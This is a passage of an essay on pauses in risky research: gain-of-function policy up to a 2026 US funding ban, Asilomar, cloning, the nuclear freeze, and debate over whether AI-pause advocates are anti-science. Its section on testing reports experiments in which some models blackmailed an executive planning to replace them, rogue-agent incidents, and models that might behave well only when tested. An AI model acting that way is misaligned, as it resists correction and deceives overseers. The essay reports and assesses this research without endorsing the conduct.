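For about a year, the experts seemed likely to settle the matter. In May 2024 the White House published rules that extended special review to more experiments. The rules were narrower than a 2023 draft that many scientists had disliked, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The critics were also fairly pleased. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus, though he was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects. Several other advocates of oversight called it imperfect but "the most robust governance and clearest set of rules in the world" in an opinion piece summarised by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

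Institutions were to start following the new rules on May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to replace those rules and suspending federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, but several scientists complained that its vague wording could stop useful, low-risk studies.

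They were right to worry. NIH suspended dozens of grants that summer, and in July the American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) wrote to the agency on behalf of 40 organisations that were "alarmed" by the suspensions. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese translation of an article in Science, 40 projects were paused. About half were on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is usually curable with antibiotics. Some of the others studied antibodies against deadly viruses without using the viruses. Few of the projects resembled the ferret experiments that had started the dispute.

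The replacement policy was due within four months of the order but took more than fourteen. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 20, 2026) bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that has one of seven outcomes. These include making an organism more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct one. An independent board must review any project that might fall under the ban, and an institution can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years for a violation.

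The new policy differs greatly from the 2017 framework, which covered pathogens likely to cause a pandemic in people. The new definition of a biological agent covers any microorganism that can harm a living thing or spoil food, water or equipment. The requirement of serious harm to society narrows this a good deal, but researchers have to guess in advance what might cause such harm. The policy lists "biological, physical, technological, informational, epistemic, etc." risks for them to consider. It also states that some research should not happen "in any circumstance", but under a footnote officials are to weigh the harm against possible medical benefits.

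Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, presented the ban as responsible science. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, Bhattacharya (2026) asked all scientists to think about the risks and benefits of every experiment. A government editorial, VOA's *U.S. Ends Gain of Function Research*, said the country remained committed to scientific innovation but that progress "must never come at the expense of public safety".

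Scientists on both sides of the old dispute disliked the wording. Lipsitch said in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) that officials could apply it in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the government intended "to put a chill on all kinds of research" into infectious diseases. Allen Segal of ASM said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps detect, prevent and treat illness.

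The suspended projects did not restart when the policy came out. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said they would stay paused until the agency had set its own requirements. One part of the government's policy gives agencies 120 days to issue such guidance, and another gives them 180. The 120 days ran out in mid-November. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of policy changes for its researchers, still listed the policy as a future change and showed no guidance from NIH. Some scientists had therefore been waiting well over a year.

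### Whether the charge protected the research

The charge failed to prevent restrictions. Virologists warned in 2023 that an anti-science movement might lead Congress to interfere, and in 2025 the U.S. president stopped many more projects than the 2014 pause had. Congress may also restrict research. The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), which a committee sent to the full Senate that September, would let an independent board block federal funding for high-risk research, much as Ebright had wanted.

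The strongest evidence that the charge helped is that officials narrowed the rules between 2023 and 2024. But researchers had also objected specifically that the draft would cover routine work and delay responses to outbreaks. Officials could act on those objections by changing a definition, as they had by granting exceptions after 2014, whereas they could not tell from a warning about an anti-science movement which definition to change.

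It is harder to say whether the charge made things worse, but *Dual-use research and research using enhanced pathogens in high-income countries* (2024) argues that something similar did. In its account, only a few laboratories do the most dangerous experiments, but ASM's long reluctance to accept regulation left the whole profession defending them. It adds that public trust fell so low that "political demagogues can score points" by attacking all gain-of-function research, dangerous or not. The article was published before Trump's order and proved a good forecast.

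However, the argument is about resistance to oversight in general, and the accusation was only a small part of that. 1619 Education similarly published the view that scientists "have done themselves no favors by shutting down legitimate inquiry" into the virus's origin. Both explanations of why people lost trust are plausible, but neither measures how many lost it because scientists had called someone anti-science or a conspiracy theorist.

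An earlier insult may have influenced Bhattacharya's support for the ban. In October 2020 he co-wrote a declaration against lockdowns, and Collins, then the NIH director, called its authors "fringe epidemiologists" in an email and asked for a "devastating published take down". Bhattacharya, who now holds Collins's old job, has often cited this as proof that the scientific establishment silenced dissent. But the insult was about lockdowns, and he could have supported the ban for the reasons he gives.

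Given the timing, the charge probably doesn't deserve much of the blame. Experts had already written stricter rules that satisfied leading critics, and Trump replaced them the day before they were due to take effect. He would very probably have done so even if virologists had welcomed the rules from the start and never mentioned an anti-science movement. His administration had promoted the laboratory theory on an official website that April, and many of his supporters blamed government scientists for the pandemic. Finishing the rules sooner might have made more difference, because rules that had been in force for several years would have been harder to dismiss. The delay was due partly to virologists who resisted the rules, partly to the pandemic, and partly to officials who had been slow since 2007.

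The virologists made an avoidable mistake by stressing that gain-of-function methods are part of a large share of biology. Lipsitch and others had spent years trying to divide the subject into a small dangerous part and a large harmless one, and the virologists treated it as a single subject. The administration then did the same and suspended work on tuberculosis. There is no evidence that officials took the idea from the virologists, but the profession would have been in a better position to object if it had helped to draw a narrow line around the most dangerous experiments.

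The health department has since moved to bar Baric from federal funding. Three scientific societies object in *Protecting strength and integrity in virology* that they know of no evidence that he broke the rules in force at the time, and that NIH had approved his work. They describe the action as part of the "attacks on virology and virologists". That description fits this case better than it fitted the 2023 debate, because the government is now using its power against a particular scientist, who had signed the 2021 letter asking for an investigation of the laboratory theory.

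## How far do the earlier disputes resemble the one over AI?

Nearly forty years before the bird flu pause, biologists voluntarily stopped another kind of experiment, and people who want an AI pause often cite their example. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford learned to join DNA from different organisms. One of his students planned to put genes from a monkey virus that can cause cancer into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. She dropped the plan after a cancer researcher warned that the bacteria might spread among people. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer made the technique simple enough for many other laboratories to use.

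In July 1974 Berg and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that might create toxic, cancer-causing or antibiotic-resistant organisms. The signatories included Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, who had discovered the structure of DNA with Crick. Laboratories around the world complied, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025). In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Nearly all of them agreed to resume the work under four levels of precautions, matched to the danger of each experiment.

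Watson regretted signing the letter even before the meeting, and called himself a "jackass" for doing it. At Asilomar he heckled that nobody could measure the risks. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) names only one other person who spoke against regulating unmeasured risks, Joshua Lederberg, who reviewed Weizenbaum's book a year later. Watson later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response which we as scientists should all be ashamed of". In a recorded interview, the DNA Learning Center's *Initial feelings on Asilomar meeting, James Watson*, he estimated the delay at a couple of years. The moratorium itself lasted about seven months, so most of that complaint is about the rules that followed.

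Watson was largely right to doubt the danger. By 1978 Berg could point to more than 250 studies with no sign of harm. NIH began relaxing its rules that year and dropped nearly all of them within a few years. No trouble appeared once scientists stopped taking the precautions, which suggests that the precautions were not the only thing preventing a disaster. But nobody had those studies in 1974, so Watson was guessing, and his colleagues could not tell whether his guess was good or reckless.

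### Four disputes compared

| | Recombinant DNA, from 1974 | Human cloning, from 1997 | Gain-of-function research, from 2011 | AI, from 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposed a pause | The technique's inventors and their colleagues | President Clinton, senators, a bioethics council, critics on the left | Flu researchers, then outside scientists and the government | A nonprofit and eminent AI scientists; company heads asked for pacing |
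| Who made the charge | Watson; later Berg, against legislators | Secular intellectuals, the biotech industry, House Democrats | Virologists | Some AI scientists, investors, officials and critics of the industry |
| Where most relevant scientists stood | They observed the pause and accepted the rules | Against cloning babies, largely for research cloning | Divided, with many virologists against broad limits | Divided about the danger and the remedy |
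| Party politics | No settled division | Republicans mostly for a full ban, Democrats split | Little division until COVID-19, then Republicans led the attack | Both parties divided |
| Could the government stop the work by withholding money? | Largely | No, because private laboratories carried on | Largely | No |
| How easily could anyone define the work? | Fairly easily, by type of experiment | Very easily | With difficulty | With difficulty; computing power is a rough measure |
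| How it ended | Rules replaced the pause, and NIH later relaxed them | No federal law; a different method made cloning unnecessary | A ban on federal funding for dangerous work, July 2026 | Unsettled in December 2026, with no general pause |

The AI dispute resembles a different earlier dispute on almost every point, so anyone who relies on a single precedent will get several things wrong. Some of the people who built AI are warning about its risks, as some of the developers of recombinant DNA did. AI scientists disagree about the size of the risk, as virologists and their critics did, and private money pays for the work, as it did for cloned embryos.

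The table also gives reason to doubt the common assumption that a pause fails because nobody can define what to stop. Congress deadlocked over cloning, which was by far the easiest work to define, while governments restricted gain-of-function research three times even though its definition was much vaguer. A bad definition mainly affects who is harmed by a restriction, as tuberculosis researchers found in 2025.

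The AI dispute differs most from the cloning dispute in its party politics. In October 2026 a conservative-led group called Humans First published an "America First AI Policy" that included export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Earlier that month, progressive groups had threatened candidates with "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulation (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). Senator Bernie Sanders has told OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause, and the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* responds by calling him a "many-manored socialist". That insult would not work against Humans First. I suspect critics made so much of effective altruism in September partly because it gave them one name for opponents who belong to no single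 party.

### Does it help to be an insider?

Critics could not easily accuse Berg and his co-signers of ignorance, or of disliking a technique they had invented, but their standing didn't protect them from ridicule. In 1977 Watson, who had signed the letter himself, called the affair "hopelessly overblown" and blamed it on paranoid colleagues, which was an accusation of fearmongering.

Outsiders who took up the alarm did not share the scientists' standing. In 1976 the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked whether Harvard's planned laboratory was the answer to "Dr. Frankenstein's dream", and the city council voted for its own three-month moratorium. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills. Berg, who had started the debate, had begun to make accusations of hysteria himself, against people who wanted to go further than he did. He wrote to a California legislator that the matter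 was "charged with hysteria" and that the legislator's bill rested on "simplistic and naive assumptions".

The accusation of being anti-science was not always fair. Cambridge appointed a review board of residents, including a nun and an engineer, which heard more than 100 hours of testimony and recommended, in effect, that the city adopt the NIH rules as local law. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, finds that such local regulation helped make modern commercial biotechnology possible in the Boston area, which now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies. The talk of Frankenstein was therefore followed by a fairly sensible outcome, and Berg was wrong to expect local politicians to halt the research.

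Amodei may be having a similar experience. Organisers of a national walkout on October 20, 2026 put his sentence about slowing the pace of AI on their website, among other insiders' warnings, under the slogan "Freeze AI Now" (Irreplaceable, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*; KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) covers the rally outside OpenAI's headquarters). Amodei had asked for a slower pace, not a freeze, but an insider whose warning impresses the public doesn't get to decide what the public then demands.

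AI's insiders have been less protected from such accusations than Berg was. Critics call Hinton and Bengio doomers, and LeCun calls Amodei deluded. Disagreement within the field probably explains much of this. Watson and Lederberg were isolated at Asilomar, whereas critics of Hinton can quote another winner of the same prize. Who makes the sacrifice also matters. Berg's group and the flu researchers of 2012 stopped their own experiments, but Hinton and Bengio are mostly asking other people to stop. Anthropic made a sacrifice with its six-week delay, but it is too small and too recent to show whether sacrifices soften critics.

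Berg and his colleagues were also lucky that outsiders didn't know about the money. In November 1974, during the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique, and Boyer's work on commercialising it led to the founding of Genentech in 1976 (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). The historian of genetics Matthew Cobb writes that Berg was horrified to learn of the patent a few weeks before the Asilomar meeting (2025, *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*). Cobb thinks that if the news had come out then, people would have seen the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves as a way to get rich quickly. The case for the moratorium would have been just as good, because the patent didn't change how dangerous any experiment was. People already know that Amodei runs a very valuable company, so he faces the suspicion that Berg escaped.

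### Where the comparisons break down

In 1975 much of the relevant work depended on public grants, so NIH could turn the scientists' recommendations into conditions for funding. The government used the same power over gain-of-function research in 2014 and 2025. It had no such power over private cloning laboratories, which carried on without federal money. AI companies also pay for their own research, so a government that wants them to stop needs a law, or control over something they can't do without. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), which treats Asilomar and the bird flu dispute as precedents for restricting access to dangerous knowledge, suggests controlling computing power. Chips are easier to control than algorithms and data, which people can easily copy.

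The commercial stakes are also far larger for AI. Cobb notes that gain-of-function research, though bitterly disputed, has no commercial implications. He argues that people have to debate a technology before it becomes a commercial reality, and that for AI it is already too late to do much. He rejects the anti-science charge, writing that calling for regulation or a ban "is not retrogressive", but he expects such calls to fail once enough money is involved.

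The history of recombinant DNA offers some support for this. Yi notes that scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the new rules during the race to clone the insulin gene, though the sums at stake were tiny by AI's standards. But Cobb is probably too pessimistic. Drug companies are rich and powerful, and they still wait years for permission to sell a new drug. It is harder to find an industry that stopped developing its main product because a government asked, as a pause would require.

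Rivalry between states hardly came up in the cloning debate, where the feared competitor was Britain. It was present at Asilomar, though most participants did not know it. According to Cobb, members of the friendly Soviet delegation were involved in a secret biological weapons programme. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes that the Biological Weapons Convention, an agreement between governments, came into force a month after the scientists met. The Soviet Union joined the convention but violated it on a huge scale, and the convention had no inspectors to detect the violations.

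Critics who say that China would ignore an AI pause therefore have a real precedent, though I think it supports demanding inspections more than refusing to negotiate. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that verification was a dominant worry. One argues that the problem might become manageable if inspectors concentrated on chips, as nuclear inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium. Another points out that this idea has limits, because chips aren't radioactive and are therefore harder to detect, and a released model can spread without any more chips crossing a border.

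The last difference is in the evidence available. Critics of the bird flu experiments could estimate the risks from records of laboratory accidents and earlier pandemics, though the numbers fitted poorly. Opponents of reproductive cloning could count deformed cloned animals. Nobody has a comparable record for the loss of control over AI. The attack on Hugging Face shows that agents can do serious things nobody asked for, but it provides little evidence about whether they could do something irreversible.

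Recombinant DNA research began with similar ignorance of the dangers. "We simply didn't know," said David Baltimore, another of the letter's signers. The scientists could, however, find out fairly safely by experimenting with weakened bacteria in sealed rooms. AI developers can also test models in isolation, but people who fear losing control worry about models more capable than any that exist, including ones that behave well because they can detect that they are being tested. If these people are right, 250 uneventful studies of today's models would reassure them much less than the same number reassured Berg. Their opponents can reasonably complain that this makes the fear very hard to refute.

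Restraint may still be more common than these difficulties suggest. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas collects dozens of technologies that governments or inventors delayed or gave up, including nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons and most of the 31 to 38 national nuclear weapons programmes that countries started or considered. He argues that people forget these cases because a weapon nobody built leaves little trace, or because they assume it would never have worked. He doesn't claim that AI is a promising candidate for restraint. Restraint was easier when a technology offered no profit along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it, and in 2022 AI did poorly on all three. The public has since become much more worried, but the other two conditions have not improved.

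### What each side's favourite comparison assumes

According to a RAND report, people already use comparisons between AI and other things to justify ways of governing it. LeCun compares AI to the printing press, a comparison that assumes society can recover from whatever goes wrong. People who want a pause usually choose Asilomar or the nuclear freeze as their comparison.

The Future of Life Institute cited the 1975 Asilomar meeting in defence of its 2023 letter, and had held a conference on AI at the same site in 2017. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) similarly uses the meeting to show that strict controls need not sacrifice progress. The comparison is good evidence for that, and a good answer to anyone who thinks a pause is anti-science by definition. But it depends on the people doing the work being few and willing to stop. Cernea Clark (2025) notes in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*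 that only a handful of laboratories could do the disputed experiments in 1975. Only a handful of companies can build the most advanced AI models, so the main problem is whether they are willing to stop. The Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* points out that development seemed to speed up after the 2023 letter, and that Elon Musk, who had signed it, started an AI company.

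People disagree about what happened at Asilomar. According to Cernea Clark's summary, the historian Luis Campos described three competing accounts to participants at a fiftieth-anniversary meeting there in February 2025, which he helped to organise. Some remember a model of responsibility, others remember needless harm to science, which was Watson's view, and others remember an elite that regulated itself so that nobody else would. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, is close to the last view. He argues that self-regulation may have won scientists autonomy in the short run but has ultimately produced "reactive distrust". *Scientific slop* is harsher, concluding that Asilomar "succeeded rhetorically while failing substantively" because scientists dropped most of the restrictions within a decade as competition grew. It leaves out the other reason they dropped them, that the experiments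 had turned out to be safe. Hurlbut's criticism is harder to answer, and it applies directly to AI companies that offer to write their own safety standards.

The nuclear freeze has become the favourite comparison of campaigners who don't trust those companies. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst, called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carry them. Lovely recommends her campaign as a model in *Freeze AI!* (2026). He thinks it won public support because the demand was simple and applied equally to both countries. Voters in three Massachusetts districts approved a freeze with 59 per cent of the vote, including in places that Reagan carried. In June 1982 about a million people rallied for it in New York, and Catholic bishops and retired admirals supported it alongside pacifists.

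Opponents of the nuclear freeze movement rarely called it anti-science. They called it naive, or worse, and Reagan said in November 1982 that foreign agents had helped to instigate it. Some investors now make a similar claim about China's role in the opposition to data centres. Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, repeats the columnist Charles Krauthammer's description of the freeze as "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity", and calls the AI campaigners dogmatic. Krauthammer's criticism at least addresses the proposal rather than its supporters. Applying it to AI, however, requires assuming that getting ahead makes a country safer, as hawks believed about warheads. The campaigners' whole worry is that advanced AI, unlike a warhead, might not stay under its owner's control.

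The campaigners also assume too much. Irreplaceable's website says that after the rally "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". The two governments never agreed to a freeze. They signed a treaty in 1987 to scrap one class of missiles, but historians dispute how much the marchers influenced it. A freeze would also have been much simpler to carry out than an AI pause, because two governments owned almost all the weapons and could watch each other's missile silos from space. People also hope that AI research will lead to cures for diseases, a benefit nobody expected from new warheads.

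Hatz argues that comparing two very different things can still be useful, because it can show what won't work. Her best example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. On one account she reviews, Moscow rejected it because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Amodei's plan has the democracies agree on limits among themselves before they approach authoritarian states, and aims to keep the democracies ahead. China's leaders could easily see it as another Baruch Plan, however sincere Amodei is about the danger.

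## When is the charge fair?

Four arguments often underlie the charge that supporters of an AI pause are anti-science. One is that warnings about AI resemble a long history of false alarms, a comparison many critics make instead of comparing AI with a single earlier technology. The others are that nobody can test the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe, that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI already does, and that the people who worry are hostile to science. Setting each argument out in steps makes it easier to see where it is weak.

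### Earlier panics

Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, helped to popularise the word "technopanic" in a 2013 law review article about fears of the internet. He blamed such panics on nostalgia, the news media's appetite for bad news and interest groups that gain from alarm, among other causes. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, applied the idea to AI. The argument runs like this:

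1. Most past alarms about new technologies were false or greatly exaggerated.
2. The alarm about AI resembles them.
3. It is therefore probably false or greatly exaggerated too.

Whether the first premise is true depends on which alarms people count. Thierer's 2013 article was about information technology, where many old fears, such as those about comic books, look foolish now. The record is different for chemicals. In 1925 Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that leaded petrol would slowly poison the public. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases in spray cans would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Both warnings were right. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner, writing for the European Environment Agency in 2013, reviewed 88 health and environmental warnings that people had cited as false alarms, and judged only four to be clearly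 false. However, some of the rest were unresolved, and Hansen and Tickner both favour precaution.

Memory distorts the record as well. People tend to call an alarm a panic only if it proves false, and remember the true ones as discoveries. An alarm can also look false afterwards because people heeded it, as when governments phased out the gases that damage the ozone layer and so prevented the worst of the harm. But nobody kept a list of the many small warnings that came to nothing, so the share of false alarms could be higher than it looks. A correct warning of human extinction can't appear in the record, because nobody would be left to write it down.

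Whether the second premise holds depends on what the resemblance is. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues list signs of a technopanic, including quasi-religious language, constant references to films like *The Terminator*, calls for sweeping controls, and silence about trade-offs. Most of these are features of how people write, and a true warning can have all of them. The definition they take from Thierer, "intense public, political, and academic responses" to a new technology, applies whether or not the danger is real. They accept that AI can pose real threats and that many of its critics are levelheaded. But their examples of extreme rhetoric include Max Tegmark's remark that a superintelligence would probably kill people because it was competent and had the wrong goals. Tegmark was describing a mechanism, and someone who disagrees could try to show that it wouldn't work.

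The comparison in the title of Lind's *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (2026) is awkward for this argument because COVID-19 killed millions of people, even if governments overreacted to it.

Given the history of false alarms, someone who knows only that people are alarmed about AI should probably still start out doubtful. But a warning that is probably false can deserve attention. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how people discuss risk in public, argues that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. A critic can fairly reply that this rule, taken alone, would let anyone demand action by inventing a terrible enough story. There also has to be some evidence that the danger is real.

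### What anyone can test

Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a sceptical talk about AI, begins with a fear that experts could check. In 1945 physicists at Los Alamos asked whether the first atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. They calculated that it would not, and trusted the answer because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI, and some critics conclude that the fear is beyond the reach of evidence:

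1. People should act on a prediction of catastrophe only if some observation could count against it.
2. No observation could count against the prediction that a future AI will destroy humanity.
3. People should therefore not act on that prediction.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published on the website of their company, Mechanize, whose critics tell them that its work will destroy the world. A reader objected that they were refusing to consider any evidence that wasn't empirical. The Los Alamos calculation partly supports the reader, since the physicists relied on theory and could not have tried the experiment first. But their theory had already passed many tests, unlike theories about superintelligence.

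The second premise is too strong. Nobody can safely test the whole prediction, but people can test parts of it, such as whether AI systems will harm people to reach a goal, whether they deceive their overseers, and whether they could do lasting damage before anyone stopped them. In June 2025 Anthropic published experiments in which 16 leading models worked as agents inside a fictional company, and some of them blackmailed an executive who planned to replace them. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to reach their goals, so the results show what models can do under pressure but don't measure how often they do it in ordinary use. The attack on Hugging Face a year later was better evidence, because nobody had staged it. But in the interview *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), Kaplan still thinks the doomers are wrong after the recent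 incidents with rogue agents, and sees the real risks elsewhere.

METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, published a more systematic assessment on October 20, 2026. It reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

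METR's judgement counts against the fear that those models were about to cause a catastrophe, so at least one version of the fear can be tested against evidence. The judgement is much less reassuring about future models, because models' abilities are growing. It also doesn't show whether a model that behaves well in tests would still behave well once it was powerful enough to get away with behaving badly.

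People who want a pause could make their fear easier to test by saying which tests a model would have to pass before work resumed. Critics sometimes treat an unknown chance of catastrophe as a low one, but they can't know that the chance is negligible if nobody can estimate it.

Sceptics can make testable claims too. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, in contrast to accounts that treat it as "a separate species". They think it could transform society, but they expect this to take decades because people and institutions adapt slowly. Observers can check that forecast year by year without knowing the motives of people who disagree with it.

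### Distraction from present harms

In 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* wrote that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", and asked people to talk about actual risks instead. This is one of the clearest examples of the charge from within mainstream science. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument behind it in two premises:

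1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, lets companies steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from the real harm that AI does today.

The argument is valid, but Swoboda and colleagues doubt its premises. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, and they think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than the worry about AI does. They think ChatGPT's success also explains the worry. They add that more money could pay for work on present problems as well as future ones. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, but readers can judge these objections for themselves.

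Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument directly. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results.

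Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The first experiment measured only capability, the second measured likelihood and impact, and the third measured all of them. The main effects of reading about existential risk were as follows:

| Rating | Experiment | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
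|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | First | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

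A p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, and researchers usually want it to be below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they were testing many hypotheses at once. Only one result suggests distraction. In the second experiment, there was a drop in how serious participants thought immediate harms would be. Its p-value was just above 0.05, and the drop did not recur in the larger third experiment, where participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whatever they had read.

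These results are good evidence that ordinary readers can worry about both kinds of harm. They are weaker evidence about legislators and newspaper editors, whom the critics mostly have in mind. Legislators have time for only a few bills and newspapers have limited front-page space, so extinction could crowd out discrimination or deepfakes in both places even if no reader's opinion changed. The experiments also measured opinions right after people read a few headlines, whereas critics complain about years of coverage. Defending the distraction argument therefore requires evidence from hearings, budgets and news coverage, and the critics who made the argument in 2023 had little of it.

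### What AI researchers believe

The fourth argument is the anti-science charge in its plainest form:

1. People who understand and respect the science of AI do not fear a catastrophe.
2. The people who want a pause do fear one.
3. Their fear must therefore come from ignorance of science or hostility to it.

Surveys of AI researchers count strongly against the first premise. In 2023 Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals, and asked some of them how likely AI was to wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that individual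 estimates run from effectively zero to near certainty. Even so, about two-thirds of the researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones.

The newest results come from a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers by the same team. Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, reports that over half of them gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, and that 72 per cent wanted the field to give safety research higher priority. Opinion may not have moved much in a year, since one version of the question already produced a median of 10 per cent in 2023. Both surveys predate the rogue-agent incidents of 2026.

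Only about 15 per cent of the people invited in 2023 took part, and those who worry may have been keener to reply, so the numbers call for caution. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that people underrate the method because they misunderstand it. But the choice of respondents can make a large difference. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard put a similar question to their audience, the average answer was 50.5 per cent. Knowing how to build AI also doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effect on civilisation. The surveys therefore can't establish how dangerous AI is, but they do show that many AI researchers share the fear, so the fear alone is not evidence of hostility to science.

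In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into premises, and sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, definitions, claims about causes, and values. On existential risk, they compared 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones. The two sides mostly differed about forecasts and causes, and seldom about current facts. For example, Yann LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy agreed about what AI could do at the time, and both regarded extinction as unacceptable, but they disagreed about how fast AI's abilities would arrive and whether people could recover from failures. Guests on one podcast aren't a representative sample, but if the pessimists were rejecting established science, more of the disagreement should have been about facts.

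Earlier survey research suggests that some members of the public worry about one technology as part of a wider dislike of science. But this can't be true of most people who worry about AI. In the Politico poll from September 2026, 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. In a Pew survey from October 2024, 76 per cent had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public interest. If both figures held at the same time, at least 39 per cent of Americans would be in both groups, which is more than half of those who worry. This calculation can't show whether people who worry trust scientists a little less than everyone else does.

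### Pinker against Alexander

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, has spent much of his career defending science and progress. Scott Alexander is a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI may wipe out humanity. On September 20, 2026, Alexander told Pinker on X that Pinker had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous" and challenged him to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calling such debates "a spectator sport", and gave his arguments in the letter instead. Alexander (2026) replied in October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, and Pinker published a much longer rejoinder in November.

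Pinker's scepticism rests on four main arguments, several of which go back to his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*:

1. Intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep growing until it becomes omniscience. Any intelligent system is better at some problems than others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.
2. Intelligence does not bring a desire for power. Evolution gave humans both, but engineers don't have to combine them.
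3. The best-known scenarios contradict themselves. People would have to be brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and the AI would have to be brilliant too, yet unable to understand what its users meant.
4. Predictions of doom may do harm, for example by making people fatalistic.

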